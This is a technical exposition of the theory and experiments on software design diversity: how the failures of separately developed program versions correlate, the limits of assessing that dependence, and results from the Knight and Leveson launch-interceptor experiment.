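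Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a government that asks economists whether a recession is coming. Half of its questions are easy, and each economist answers them correctly with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and each economist answers them correctly with probability 0.49. One economist is right 74% of the time, but a very large panel is right only 50% of the time, because it answers every easy question correctly and every difficult one wrongly. Accuracy on the difficult questions falls slowly as the panel grows, because 0.49 is close to one half. A panel of 1,001 would still get a difficult question right about a quarter of the time.

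They replace Condorcet's assumption about competence with the requirement that a voter's chance of being right exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. This is Eckhardt and Lee's condition with right answers in place of failures, and the conclusion matches too. Larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but the probability of a correct decision approaches the probability that the question is easy, meaning that a voter is more likely than not to get it right, plus half the probability that a voter's chance is exactly one half. This limit is one only if every question is easy.

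### When the wrong answers differ

The one-half threshold comes from requiring an outright majority. Eckhardt and Lee count a vote as failed whenever most versions fail, even if their wrong answers all differ. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (1987), McAllister, Sun and Vouk studied a voter that picks the most common answer instead. If five of eleven versions are right and the other six split evenly between two wrong answers, no answer has a majority, but the most common one is correct.

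If versions fail independently and all wrong answers are equally likely, adding versions helps as long as each version is right with probability above 1/r, where r is the number of possible answers. When there are only two possible answers, such as whether or not to shut down a reactor, all wrong versions give the same answer and the threshold is one half.

When a demand has three possible answers and a difficulty of 0.6, the result of a large vote depends on whether the failing versions agree. If they split evenly between the two wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 30% of the votes and the correct answer gets 40%, so the vote is almost always right. If they all give the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60% and the vote is almost always wrong. McAllister and colleagues warn that one conspicuous fault can have this effect even when many answers are possible. Picking the most common answer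 therefore protects much better against scattered errors than against a shared misreading of the specification.

### Why a 1-out-of-2 pair never reverses

Adding a second version to make a 1-out-of-2 system cannot make failure more likely on any demand, because the pair fails with probability θ², which is never more than θ. If any one of n versions is enough, the probability is θⁿ. The added versions cannot outvote a correct one in such a system. As the number of versions grows, the overall probability of failure falls towards the probability of a demand with θ = 1, on which every program fails.

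This also makes a pair more reliable than a three-version vote from the same population. The vote fails on a demand with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which exceeds the pair's θ² by 2θ²(1 − θ). For small θ, the vote fails about three times as often as the pair. In the five-demand example, the pair fails with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.0063 for the vote and 0.0058 for a single version.

A 1-out-of-2 system responds whenever either version calls for it, so engineers can use one only where that response is known to be safe. Shutting down a reactor is safe in this sense, but when two programs disagree about the angle of an aircraft's flaps, neither angle is safe by default. Even for the reactor, each extra version may cause more needless shutdowns, which the probability of failing to shut down doesn't include.

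## What changes when versions are made different on purpose

In the 1985 model, both teams find the same demands difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. These teams may find different demands difficult, and the probability that both programs fail together can then be lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

### A difficulty function for each method

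Engineers call it forced diversity when a manager imposes differences between versions instead of leaving them to chance. The manager might require two teams to use different programming languages or testing methods, or run two AI coding agents on different models. Littlewood and colleagues cite the flight control software of the Airbus A320 as an industrial example.

Littlewood and Miller described a development method as a sequence of decisions, such as which language to use and how to test. Changing the decisions makes some programs more likely and others less likely or even impossible. Each method therefore has its own difficulty function:

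θA(x) = the probability that a randomly drawn program built by method A fails on demand x

The teams still work in isolation, so on a known demand x their programs both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The first term is the product of the two average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if demands that are unusually difficult under one method tend to be unusually difficult under the other, and negative if they tend to be unusually easy. Eckhardt and Lee's model is the special case in which θA and θB are the same function, so the covariance becomes the variance in their formula.

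This invented example has four equally common kinds of demand. A program built by method A fails on 2% of demands on average, and so does a program built by any of three alternative methods, B₁, B₂ and B₃.

| | A | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the first kind | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Difficulty of the second kind | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Difficulty of the third kind | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
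| Difficulty of the fourth kind | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| One version fails | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fails together with a version built by A | – | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Covariance with A | – | +0.0001 | 0 | −0.0001 |

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 gives 0.0004, which is correct only for B₂. In the extreme case, every demand is completely safe under at least one of the two methods, so the pair never fails, even if both programs contain faults.

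### Why negative covariance is rare

Every demand in this example causes some programs to fail, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that the four kinds make up only 4% of demands and that every program handles the other 96% correctly. Methods A and B₃ still have opposite strengths on the 4%. Each version now fails with probability 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008, and both fail together with probability 0.04 × 0.0003 = 0.000012, which is about 19 times the product of their separate failure probabilities. The covariance is now positive because the 96% of demands that are easy under both methods outweigh the methods' differences on the rest.

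Salako rewrites the covariance in a form that makes the difficulty plain:

Cov = P(both fail) × P(both work) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails)

If two programs are reliable, both will work on almost every demand. Suppose each fails on one in 1,000 demands. The covariance is then negative only if they fail together on fewer than about one in a million, so the demands that cause trouble for one method must rarely cause trouble for the other.

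Littlewood and Miller looked for negative covariance in two sets of experimental data by calculating correlations, which always have the same sign as covariances. The correlation was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in data from an error-seeding experiment that Knight and Ammann reported in 1985. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one". In error seeding, experimenters plant faults in programs, so the result presumably depends partly on where they plant them. Finding the negative correlation also took 13 programs built by one method and 29 by the other, far more than any real project would have.

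Two particular programs can also have negatively correlated failures, but Salako reports that this was not the case for any Knight and Leveson pair that failed together at least once.

If an assessor could show that the covariance was negative, multiplying the two failure probabilities would give an upper limit on how often both versions in an average pair fail together. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that assumption for a real system. They are also cautious about functional diversity, where subsystems do the same job by different physical principles. For example, an aircraft may estimate its speed with different kinds of instrument. The sensors are then less likely to break together, but the programs that process their readings may not fail independently, because the developers of both may find the same situations difficult.

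### How the 1985 model is pessimistic

Mixing methods has a guaranteed benefit even when the covariance is positive. The square of θA − θB is never negative, so neither is its average:

E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θA × θB] ≥ 0

Rearranging gives

E[θA × θB] ≤ ½ × (E[θA²] + E[θB²])

The left side is the probability that a mixed pair, AB, fails. The right side is the average of that probability for the two unmixed pairs, AA and BB, each of which follows the 1985 model. A mixed pair's probability of failure is therefore at most this average, and the gap is half the average squared difference between the methods' difficulties. It follows that a mixed pair is at least as reliable as the less reliable unmixed pair.

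If a manager has no idea which method is better, building AB is at least as reliable as tossing a coin to choose between AA and BB, which gives the average of their failure probabilities. If AA and BB are equally reliable, AB is at least as reliable as either. Littlewood illustrates this with pairs of hardware components, using an invented record of 20 demands. He estimates failure probabilities of 0.0906 for AA, 0.0756 for BB and 0.0656 for AB. AB is the most reliable of the three, but its failure probability is more than twice the 0.0288 expected if its components failed independently.

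The guarantee that AB is no worse than either unmixed pair requires AA and BB to be equally reliable as pairs. Equally reliable single versions are not enough, although Littlewood and colleagues suggest that they are. Suppose half of all demands have a difficulty of 0.03 under method A and 0.04 under method B, and the other half have a difficulty of 0.01 under A and zero under B. A single version fails with probability 0.02 under either method. But AA fails with probability 0.0005, BB with 0.0008 and AB with 0.0006, so replacing one version in AA with a B version makes the pair less reliable.

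### When the better method should be used twice

If method A is at least as good as method B on every demand, a pair of versions both built with A is at least as reliable as a mixed pair, and a mixed pair is at least as reliable as a pair both built with B. Any benefit from mixing must come from demands on which B is better.

Even with negative covariance, AB can be less reliable than AA if B is weak enough. Suppose half of all demands have a difficulty of 0.03 under A and 0.02 under B, and the other half have a difficulty of 0.01 under A and 0.10 under B. The covariance is negative, so AB fails with probability 0.0008 rather than the 0.0012 obtained by multiplying the two methods' average failure probabilities. But AA fails with probability 0.0005, so choosing the methods with the lowest covariance would give the worse pair.

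Two mediocre methods can also make the best pair. Suppose method C has difficulties of 0.05 and 0.001 on the two halves, and method D has the reverse. A single version built by either method is less reliable than one built by A, but the pair CD fails with probability 0.00005, a tenth as often as AA.

Managers rarely have figures like these. Littlewood and colleagues point out that what people know about a development method usually concerns the mistakes programmers make with it. How often those mistakes cause failures also depends on which demands occur in use. Judging the effect of several differences together is harder still. Two languages and two testing methods give four ways to build a version, and a manager who knows how much the languages differ and how much the testing methods differ can't tell from that how much the four combinations differ.

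Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, tested the effect of imposing differences between versions, using a large population of programs. Some combinations of differences reduced joint failures much more than leaving diversity to chance did. But the gains varied a lot with the differences imposed and the problem the programs solved, and the results did not support a general rule that more diversity is better.

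### Spreading three methods over five versions

Suppose a system has five versions and works if any one of them works, but only three methods, A, B and C, are available for building them. Littlewood and Miller proved that the best design uses every method and divides the versions among them as evenly as possible. Building two versions with A, two with B and one with C is therefore at least as good as building three with A, one with B and one with C.

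The proof assumes that the manager has no reason to prefer one method to another, so that exchanging their labels would not change any of the failure probabilities. AAABC and ABBBC are then equally likely to fail. Comparing them with AABBC gives

E[θA³θBθC] + E[θAθB³θC] − 2E[θA²θB²θC] = E[θAθBθC × (θA − θB)²] ≥ 0

The first two terms are equal, so neither can be smaller than E[θA²θB²θC], the probability that AABBC fails.

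The preference reverses if the manager knows the difficulties and the demand. Suppose a demand has difficulties of 0.1 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.3 under C. AAABC fails on it with probability 0.00006, and AABBC with probability 0.00012. Littlewood describes this reversal as general, saying that spreading the methods is best on average but that someone who knows which method suits the circumstances should use it more.

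### Why votes are different

A majority vote among three versions can be less reliable when each version is built by a different method than when all three are built by the same method. Littlewood and colleagues report that this can happen even when the methods produce equally reliable single versions. The same-method vote can in turn be less reliable than three copies of a single program.

An invented example shows how. Three kinds of demand each have probability 0.001, and no program fails on any other demand.

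| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the first kind | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Difficulty of the second kind | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Difficulty of the third kind | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A single version fails with probability 0.0018, and so does a vote among three copies of it. A vote among three versions written separately using one method fails with probability 0.0019, and a vote among one version from each method fails with probability 0.0024. Every troublesome demand is safe under one method, but the versions from the other two both fail on it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and then they outvote the correct version. A system that needed only one of these three versions to work would never fail.

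A short calculation shows when mixing helps. On a demand with difficulties a, b and c under the three methods, the average failure probability of the three single-method votes exceeds that of the mixed vote by

½ × [(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²] × [1 − ⅔(a + b + c)]

If the three difficulties differ on a demand, mixing helps when their average is below one half, because the last bracket is then positive, and does harm when the average is above one half. For software that most teams get right on every demand, spreading the methods is therefore at least as good as picking one at random and using it for all three versions. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best three-version vote whose conditions could be verified in practice.

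### When something affects both teams

All these results assume that the teams develop their versions in complete isolation. Salako and Strigini extended the model to include common influences, which are unpredictable events or circumstances that affect both projects. Examples are a change of deadline or a shared set of test cases.

Suppose a program fails on a particular demand with probability 0.01 if its team has enough time and 0.03 if the client brings the deadline forward, which happens half of the time. Each program fails on that demand with probability 0.02. If the deadlines changed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0004. But if both teams have the same deadline, the probability is

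½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.03² = 0.0005

One program's failure is evidence that the deadline was tight, which makes the other more likely to fail. The failures are therefore dependent even when the demand is known. Averaging over demands adds a third term to Littlewood and Miller's formula:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + the average, over demands, of the covariance that common influences cause

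If both teams use the same method and the influences affect them in the same way, both covariances are variances, so neither can be negative. Common influences then make joint failures at least as frequent as in the 1985 model with the same difficulty function. An assessor who knows that the deadline moved can treat the change as one of the conditions both teams worked under. The change then alters the two difficulty functions and no longer contributes to the third term.

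### When separating the teams helps

If both teams test their programs on the same randomly generated cases, a fault that these cases miss may survive in both programs. If each team instead generates its own cases by the same procedure, each program is as reliable on average as before, but a fault missed by one team's cases is no longer necessarily missed by the other's. Salako and Strigini proved that, for teams using the same method, replacing a common influence with separate ones in this way never makes joint failures more likely on average.

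They proved the same result for teams using different methods, provided the influence never causes a negative covariance on any demand, whatever the other common influences are. A shared deadline plausibly satisfies this condition, since extra time should help both teams on every demand.

The result holds only if each team remains as likely as before to write any particular program, which is hard to arrange. Cancelling the shared tests would remove the common influence, but it would leave more faults in both programs. Buying one version ready-made would free it from the shared deadline, but the supplier would probably work differently in other ways too.

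Contact between teams can make their programs more dependent and also make the pair more reliable. Suppose an ambiguous clause in the specification leads each isolated team to a wrong reading with probability 0.2. On demands that involve the clause, both programs fail with probability 0.04. Now suppose the manager sends both teams a clarification that is wrong with probability 0.02 and otherwise leads both to the correct reading. If one program fails on such a demand, the other is now certain to fail too, but the probability that both fail has dropped to 0.02.

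Boeing argued against diverse software for the 777 on the grounds that isolating the teams would restrict useful communication. Salako and Strigini reply that partly separated teams might do better than either completely isolated teams or a single version. They have no general rule for when communication between teams helps. It helps if the benefit of removing errors in the specification outweighs the risk of spreading a mistaken view from one team to the other.

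They also proved that the case for mixing methods holds even when versions share influences. If AA and BB fail equally often on average, AB fails no more often than either.

Some kinds of coordination between teams reduce joint failures. For example, a manager could let one team choose an algorithm and require the other to use a different one. Suppose there are two suitable algorithms, and programs using them fail on a certain demand with probabilities 0.03 and 0.01. If the first team chooses at random and the second must take the other algorithm, both programs fail with probability 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. If isolated teams each chose at random, both programs would fail with probability 0.0004, a third more often.

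## What the model assumes and what it cannot tell an assessor

Eckhardt and Lee gave assessors a good reason not to multiply two programs' failure probabilities, but assessors cannot use the model to work out how often a particular pair will fail together, because its results are averages over all the programs that teams might have written. The results also depend on assumptions about teams, demands, failures, voters and testing that real projects meet only roughly.

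### Teams as a random sample

The model treats each version as an independent random draw from one population of programs, but companies choose teams by taking bids or using the staff they have. Eckhardt and Lee admit that even experiments will seldom use a strict random sample. They argue that anyone who repeated a project would be unsure which demands the new versions would fail on, and that random sampling is a meaningful way to describe this uncertainty for judging how well diversity works in the long run.

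A better defence of assuming that the teams work independently is that the assumption favours diversity. For teams using the same method, the shared influences that Salako and Strigini studied never make joint failures rarer on average. An assessor who doubts that the teams were independent therefore has even less reason to multiply their programs' failure probabilities, unless the manager deliberately steered the teams towards different solutions.

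### Demands that arrive independently

Months may pass between one demand on a reactor's protection system and the next, so treating the demands as independent is reasonable. But an aircraft's control program reads its sensors many times a second, and each reading resembles the last, so a program that fails on one reading will probably fail on the next. Its output also depends on values stored from earlier readings. Once a fault corrupts those values in one version, the two versions no longer work from the same input.

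Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, recommend treating a longer period, such as a whole flight, as one demand. Separate flights are close enough to independent for the model to apply, but a test of 4,600 demands then requires 4,600 flights. If an assessor instead treats each sensor reading as a demand, the chance that two versions both fail at some point in a flight could be higher or lower than the product of their separate chances, even if they fail independently on every reading in given conditions.

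The formula for joint failure doesn't assume that successive demands are independent, because it concerns one demand at a time. That assumption matters when an assessor estimates a failure probability from a series of tests or calculates the chance of completing a long mission.

The demand profile, Q, may also change, as it did when software from Ariane 4 flew on Ariane 5. Measured failure probabilities may then no longer apply, but the model's central result still holds, because the variance of θ can't be negative under any profile.

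### Wrong answers and perfect voters

The 1985 model counts every wrong output as a failure, even if the system detects it. When versions disagree, the system can detect the problem and hand control to a person or go into a safe state, as the Swedish signalling system did by turning its lights red. Eckhardt and Lee accept that detected failures are potentially less serious, but they were concerned with critical functions such as flight control, and assumed that nobody could take over adequately and that there was no safe state. Where a safe state exists, the model overstates the danger. For example, if two versions give the same wrong answer in only a tenth of their joint failures, and a comparison catches the rest, dangerous failures are a tenth as common as the rate calculated from the formula.

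The model also assumes a perfect voter, so it underestimates how often the system will fail. A real voter is another program or circuit. If it fails on one demand in 100,000, the system will fail about that often even if every version is perfect. The voter may also raise false alarms when correct versions disagree. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the added complexity might cancel the benefit of diversity, mainly in systems that use voting or continuous control. The problem hardly arises for a reactor with two separate channels, because either one can trigger a shutdown whatever the other does.

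### Programs that change under test

In the 1985 model, the versions are finished programs. In practice, teams test their versions and repair the faults they find, which makes each version more reliable but can also make the versions more alike. Popov and Littlewood extended the model to include testing and repair in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004). They assumed that testers recognise every failure and that programmers repair the underlying fault without adding new ones.

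Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly drawn program still fails on demand x after its team has tested it with a set of test cases, t, and repaired it. The average of ξ(x, t) over all the sets that testers might have generated is ζ(x), the difficulty of x after testing. If each team generates its own set, then

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)²

Testing is then simply part of how a team produces its version, and the original model applies with ζ in place of θ. If both teams use the same set, the result is

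P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + the variance of ξ(x, t) over the possible sets

The versions' failures are now dependent even on a known demand, because a fault that the shared tests miss can survive in both.

Suppose that 20% of programs contain a certain fault that makes them fail on x, and that a randomly generated set of tests exposes it half the time:

| Testing | One version fails on x | Both versions fail on x |
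|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| One set, used by both teams | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| A separate set for each team | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Two sets, both used by both teams | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Separate test sets are better than one shared set, but teams can still exchange them. Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests are hard to generate but easy to run, it makes sense to run both sets on both versions. They expected this to make the pair more reliable as well as each version. In this example, it improves each version but leaves the pair's reliability unchanged.

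Back-to-back testing can make each version more reliable without making the pair more reliable. Testers run both versions on the same cases and investigate only when the outputs differ. Suppose that each version fails on one demand in 1,000, and that on one in 10,000 both fail with identical outputs. After exhaustive testing and repair, only the identical failures remain. Each version then fails on one demand in 10,000, but so does the pair, just as it did before testing. The second version no longer prevents any of the first version's failures, although it prevented nine in ten of them before testing.

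Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, considers what proportion of one version's faults the other version shares. If both teams remove faults in the same order, and that order is unrelated to how common each fault is, the proportion stays about the same on average. If one team removes them in random order instead, the proportion falls by the same factor as the number of faults. For example, if the versions share a tenth of their faults and testing removes nine faults in ten from each, they will share about a hundredth of those that remain.

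### One particular pair

An assessor has to judge two programs that already exist, so the only uncertainty left is which demand will come next. If ω_A(x) and ω_B(x) are the two programs' scores on demand x, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the covariance formula for two known versions becomes

P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + Cov(ω_A, ω_B)

where P_A and P_B are the two versions' probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). The formula has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's, but θ could take any value between 0 and 1, whereas ω is always one or the other.

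The joint probability can be anything from zero to the smaller of P_A and P_B, depending on how much the failure sets overlap. If P_A is 0.001 and P_B is 0.0005, multiplying them gives one joint failure in two million demands, but the true rate could be between zero and one in 2,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, report that researchers had found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation.

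Eckhardt and Lee compare this with hardware, where engineers want to know the reliability of a particular device but usually predict it from tests on others of its type. Software assessors are in a weaker position, because a manufacturer can test hundreds of pumps of one design, but a company that commissions two versions has only two programs from the population.

Testers can learn more by dividing demands into classes. Suppose that 10% of demands arrive while a plant is starting up, and that each version fails on 1% of these but only 0.01% of the rest. Each version's overall pfd is 0.00109, which gives 0.0000012 when squared. Multiplying within each class and then averaging gives

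0.1 × 0.01² + 0.9 × 0.0001² = 0.00001

This is about eight times as high. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator use such a figure as a claim limit and reject any claim that the pair is more reliable than this. The pair may still be less reliable than the limit, because some demands within each class will probably be harder than others for both teams.

### When a worse average gives a better guarantee

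Regulators usually set a limit on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and ask how likely a system is to meet it. The method that produces the best pairs on average may not be the one most likely to meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.001. With method A, 95% of pairs have a pfd of 0.00001 and the other 5% have a pfd of 0.002. With method B, every pair has a pfd of 0.0005. Method A's average is 0.00011, less than a quarter of B's, but 5% of its pairs miss the limit, while all of B's meet it. Littlewood and colleagues, who illustrate the same point with two hypothetical curves, knew of no study that had found such a case but could not rule one out.

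They also describe a hypothetical case in which the average understates the benefit of diversity. Adding a second version only halves the average pfd, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but the pfd that an assessor can claim with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if nearly all versions shared a few faults and the worst versions also had extra faults, which caused failures on different demands in different versions. The second version would give little protection against the shared faults but a lot against the extra ones.

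Even complete knowledge of the difficulty function θ and the demand profile would not give an assessor the whole distribution of pfds, although Littlewood and colleagues write that the two together determine it. Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the model describes each demand in isolation and doesn't include the chance that one program fails on several particular demands.

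Suppose that two demands, each with probability 0.001, have a difficulty of 0.1 and that all others have a difficulty of zero. In one population, the same 10% of programs fail on both demands. In another, 10% fail on the first demand and a different 10% fail on the second. Both populations have the same difficulty function, and the average pair in each has a pfd of 0.00002. But 1% of pairs from the first population have a pfd of 0.002, while 2% of pairs from the second have a pfd of 0.001. If the limit is 0.001, every pair from the second population meets it, but some pairs from the first don't.

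### Why the difficulties stay unknown

To estimate θ(x) for a single demand, someone would have to run many separately written programs on it. If θ(x) were 0.01, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 programs failed on that demand. Experimenters with dozens of versions can make rough estimates, but an industrial project has two or three versions and an enormous number of possible demands.

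Partial knowledge may still be useful. Bishop and Strigini, in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, take this approach. The simplest limit of this kind follows directly from the model. If no demand has a difficulty above m, then θ² is never more than m × θ, so

P(both fail) ≤ m × E[θ]

In Eckhardt and Lee's invented population of mostly reliable programs, the hardest demand has a difficulty of 0.10. An assessor who knew only this and the average pfd could conclude that a pair fails at most a tenth as often as one version. The true figure was about a thirty-fourth. But the assessor would still need grounds for believing that no demand had a difficulty above 0.10, and the limit would apply only to the average pair.

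### Testing the pair directly

An assessor can avoid having to estimate dependence by testing the two versions together as one system. Showing with 99% confidence that the system's pfd is no worse than 1 in 1,000 again takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, or 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. The protection software at Sizewell B had to meet the stricter target until the regulator accepted 1 in 1,000, after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

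To be 99% confident that a continuously running system averages at least 10,000 hours between failures, an assessor needs about 46,000 hours of testing without a failure, which is more than five years. For an average of 100,000 hours, the testing takes more than 50 years. A cautious assessor also restarts the count after every repair, since the repair may have introduced a new fault.

Recording each version's failures as well as the pair's should make the test more informative. Littlewood and colleagues tried this with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible pfd and revises those probabilities as results arrive. In their example, an assessor already knows that the versions have pfds of 0.001 and 0.0005, and considers every possible joint pfd equally likely. Before testing, there is a 95% chance that the joint pfd is below 0.000475. After 10,000 demands without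 a joint failure, that limit falls to 0.000286. If the assessor also counts the versions' individual failures, ten for one and five for the other, the limit falls to 0.00018, because fifteen separate failures are evidence that the failure sets don't overlap much.

If neither version fails in the test, the same calculation raises the limit to 0.000485, so a perfect test makes the pair look worse. This happens because the assessor has taken the two pfds as certain. With the pfds fixed, a test without failures is more likely only if the versions fail on the same demands, which leaves more demands on which both work. In reality, such a test would suggest that the two pfds were wrong. The type of starting distribution that statisticians would normally choose for convenience avoids this paradox, but then the versions' separate records don't affect the estimate for the pair.

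### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation rules require that catastrophic failures not be expected in the life of an aircraft type. Engineers usually interpret this as a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish such a low probability. If a system has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of failing in a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

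Extrapolating from a program's improvement during debugging doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to project how many more faults programmers would have to remove to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For one program, the total was 17 faults. Finding the last of them would take about 42 years, even for a slow system that handles one input a minute and with tests running a thousand times faster than real use.

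Building several versions would solve the problem if they failed independently. Suppose three versions each run once a second and fail on one execution in a million. A majority vote would then have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. To show that the system achieves 10⁻⁸, testers would have to show that joint failures are at least that rare, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

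A long test without joint failures can also be misleading. In one example, each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, so if they were independent they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true rate is once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting 100 years still has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An assessor who took this as proof of independence would believe that joint failures were a thousand times rarer than they are. Experiments therefore cannot confirm independence for programs that hardly ever fail, although they can refute it when programs fail fairly often.

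None of this shows that extremely reliable software can't exist. Littlewood and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for functions that might affect safety, based on measurements of some control and monitoring systems. But such figures become available only after years of use, and regulators have to decide before the system enters service. Butler and Finelli conclude that a choice between diverse programs and formal proof for such systems must depend on extrapolation or on reasoning that experiments can't check.

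### Counting possible faults

Popov and Strigini looked for predictions that an assessor could use, by modelling the faults that a team might leave in a program instead of the difficulty of each demand. There is a fixed list of possible faults. Fault i is present in a finished version with probability pᵢ, and a demand triggers it with probability qᵢ. If no demand can trigger more than one fault, then on average

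P(one version fails) = the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ

P(both versions fail) = the sum of pᵢ² × qᵢ ≤ p_max × P(one version fails)

where p_max is the probability of the most common fault. An assessor who believes that no fault survives in more than 10% of a developer's finished programs should therefore expect a pair to be at least ten times as reliable as one version, on average.

To go beyond averages, Popov and Strigini assumed that faults occur independently of each other within a version, and that there are enough of them for the pfd to follow a bell curve. Whatever pfd limit an assessor can claim for one version, the limit for a pair at the same level of confidence is then smaller by a factor of at least √(p_max × (1 + p_max)):

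| Probability of the most common fault | Pair's average pfd, at most | Pair's pfd limit, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × one version's | 0.87 × one version's |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × one version's | 0.33 × one version's |
| 0.01 | 0.01 × one version's | 0.10 × one version's |

They call their assumptions "obviously false" but argue that the errors are usually small. For example, one misunderstanding may cause several faults, but an assessor can treat faults that always occur together as a single larger fault. Bishop checked the independence of faults against the 27 programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. If faults were independent, about five programs would be expected to have none, and six had none. This is weak support, because with so few programs any number from one to nine would have fitted about as well.

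The assumption that no demand triggers more than one fault can cause larger errors. In an earlier example, programmers got each calculation wrong 1% of the time, and half of all demands used twenty calculations. An assessor who took p_max to be 0.01 would expect a pair to be 100 times as reliable as one version, but the pair was only about six times as reliable. Popov and Strigini acknowledge that large overlaps between faults would make their estimates of the benefit of diversity unreliable.

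The benefit of diversity can also shrink as developers improve. Suppose only two faults are possible, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. One version contains a fault with probability 0.145, and two versions share one with probability 0.0125, so sharing a fault is 11.6 times less likely. If better tools eliminate the rarer fault, these probabilities fall to 0.1 and 0.01, and the ratio falls to 10. Popov and Strigini proved that the ratio always rises if every fault becomes less likely in the same proportion, but they doubt that real improvements are that uniform.

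Estimating p_max is easier than estimating θ for every demand, because experienced assessors have seen which mistakes developers make. But they have mostly seen the mistakes that reviews and tests catch easily, whereas p_max depends on the faults that remain in finished programs.

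## Experiments with programs written by people

Experimenters can commission dozens of versions of one program, more than any industrial project could afford, and count how many fail on each demand. They have found that separately written versions fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, but that combining versions still makes failures much rarer on average.

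### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson designed their 1986 experiment to test statistical independence, which earlier experimenters had either assumed or been unable to check. The task came from an aerospace company. A program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and must decide whether to launch a missile at the object that produced them. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results using rules supplied with the input. The program produces 241 true-or-false values, and the experimenters counted an error in any of them as a failure.

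Twenty-seven students wrote the program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. About half were undergraduates, and most had worked as programmers for only a few months. The experimenters told them not to discuss the project and answered their questions by email. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right answers. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The experimenters used a different set of cases for each program, because a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

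Between May and September 1984, the experimenters ran every version on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million. Each case represented an unusual radar event. Knight and Leveson estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million such events.

The versions were good. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures in a million cases, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0007. If they had failed independently, Shape of Code calculates, two or more would have failed together on 127 cases. They did so on 1,255. Knight and Leveson measured the discrepancy with the statistic

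z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) = 100.51

where K is the 1,255 coincident failures, n is the million cases and P is the probability, under independence, that at least two versions fail on a case. The observed number is therefore about 100 standard deviations above the expected one. A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

The total of 1,255 understates the dependence, because it counts a case once however many versions fail on it. The published failure counts allow a fuller comparison:

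| Versions failing on a case | Cases observed | Cases expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| 1 | 15,206 | 18,708 |
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 242 | less than 0.01 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | less than 0.01 |

Three or more versions failed together on 704 cases, where independence predicts less than one.

The observed column also roughly shows the difficulty function, θ. More than 98% of cases caused no failures, and the two hardest each caused eight of the 27 versions to fail, or about 30%. This resembles Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical population of mostly reliable programs from a year earlier, in which about 99% of demands caused no failures and the hardest had a difficulty of 0.10. When one of Knight and Leveson's versions failed, another chosen at random also failed about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% across all cases.

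### Why the versions failed together

The experimenters found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs. More than one of them failed on the same case only eight times, so programmers can evidently make the same mistake without their programs often failing together.

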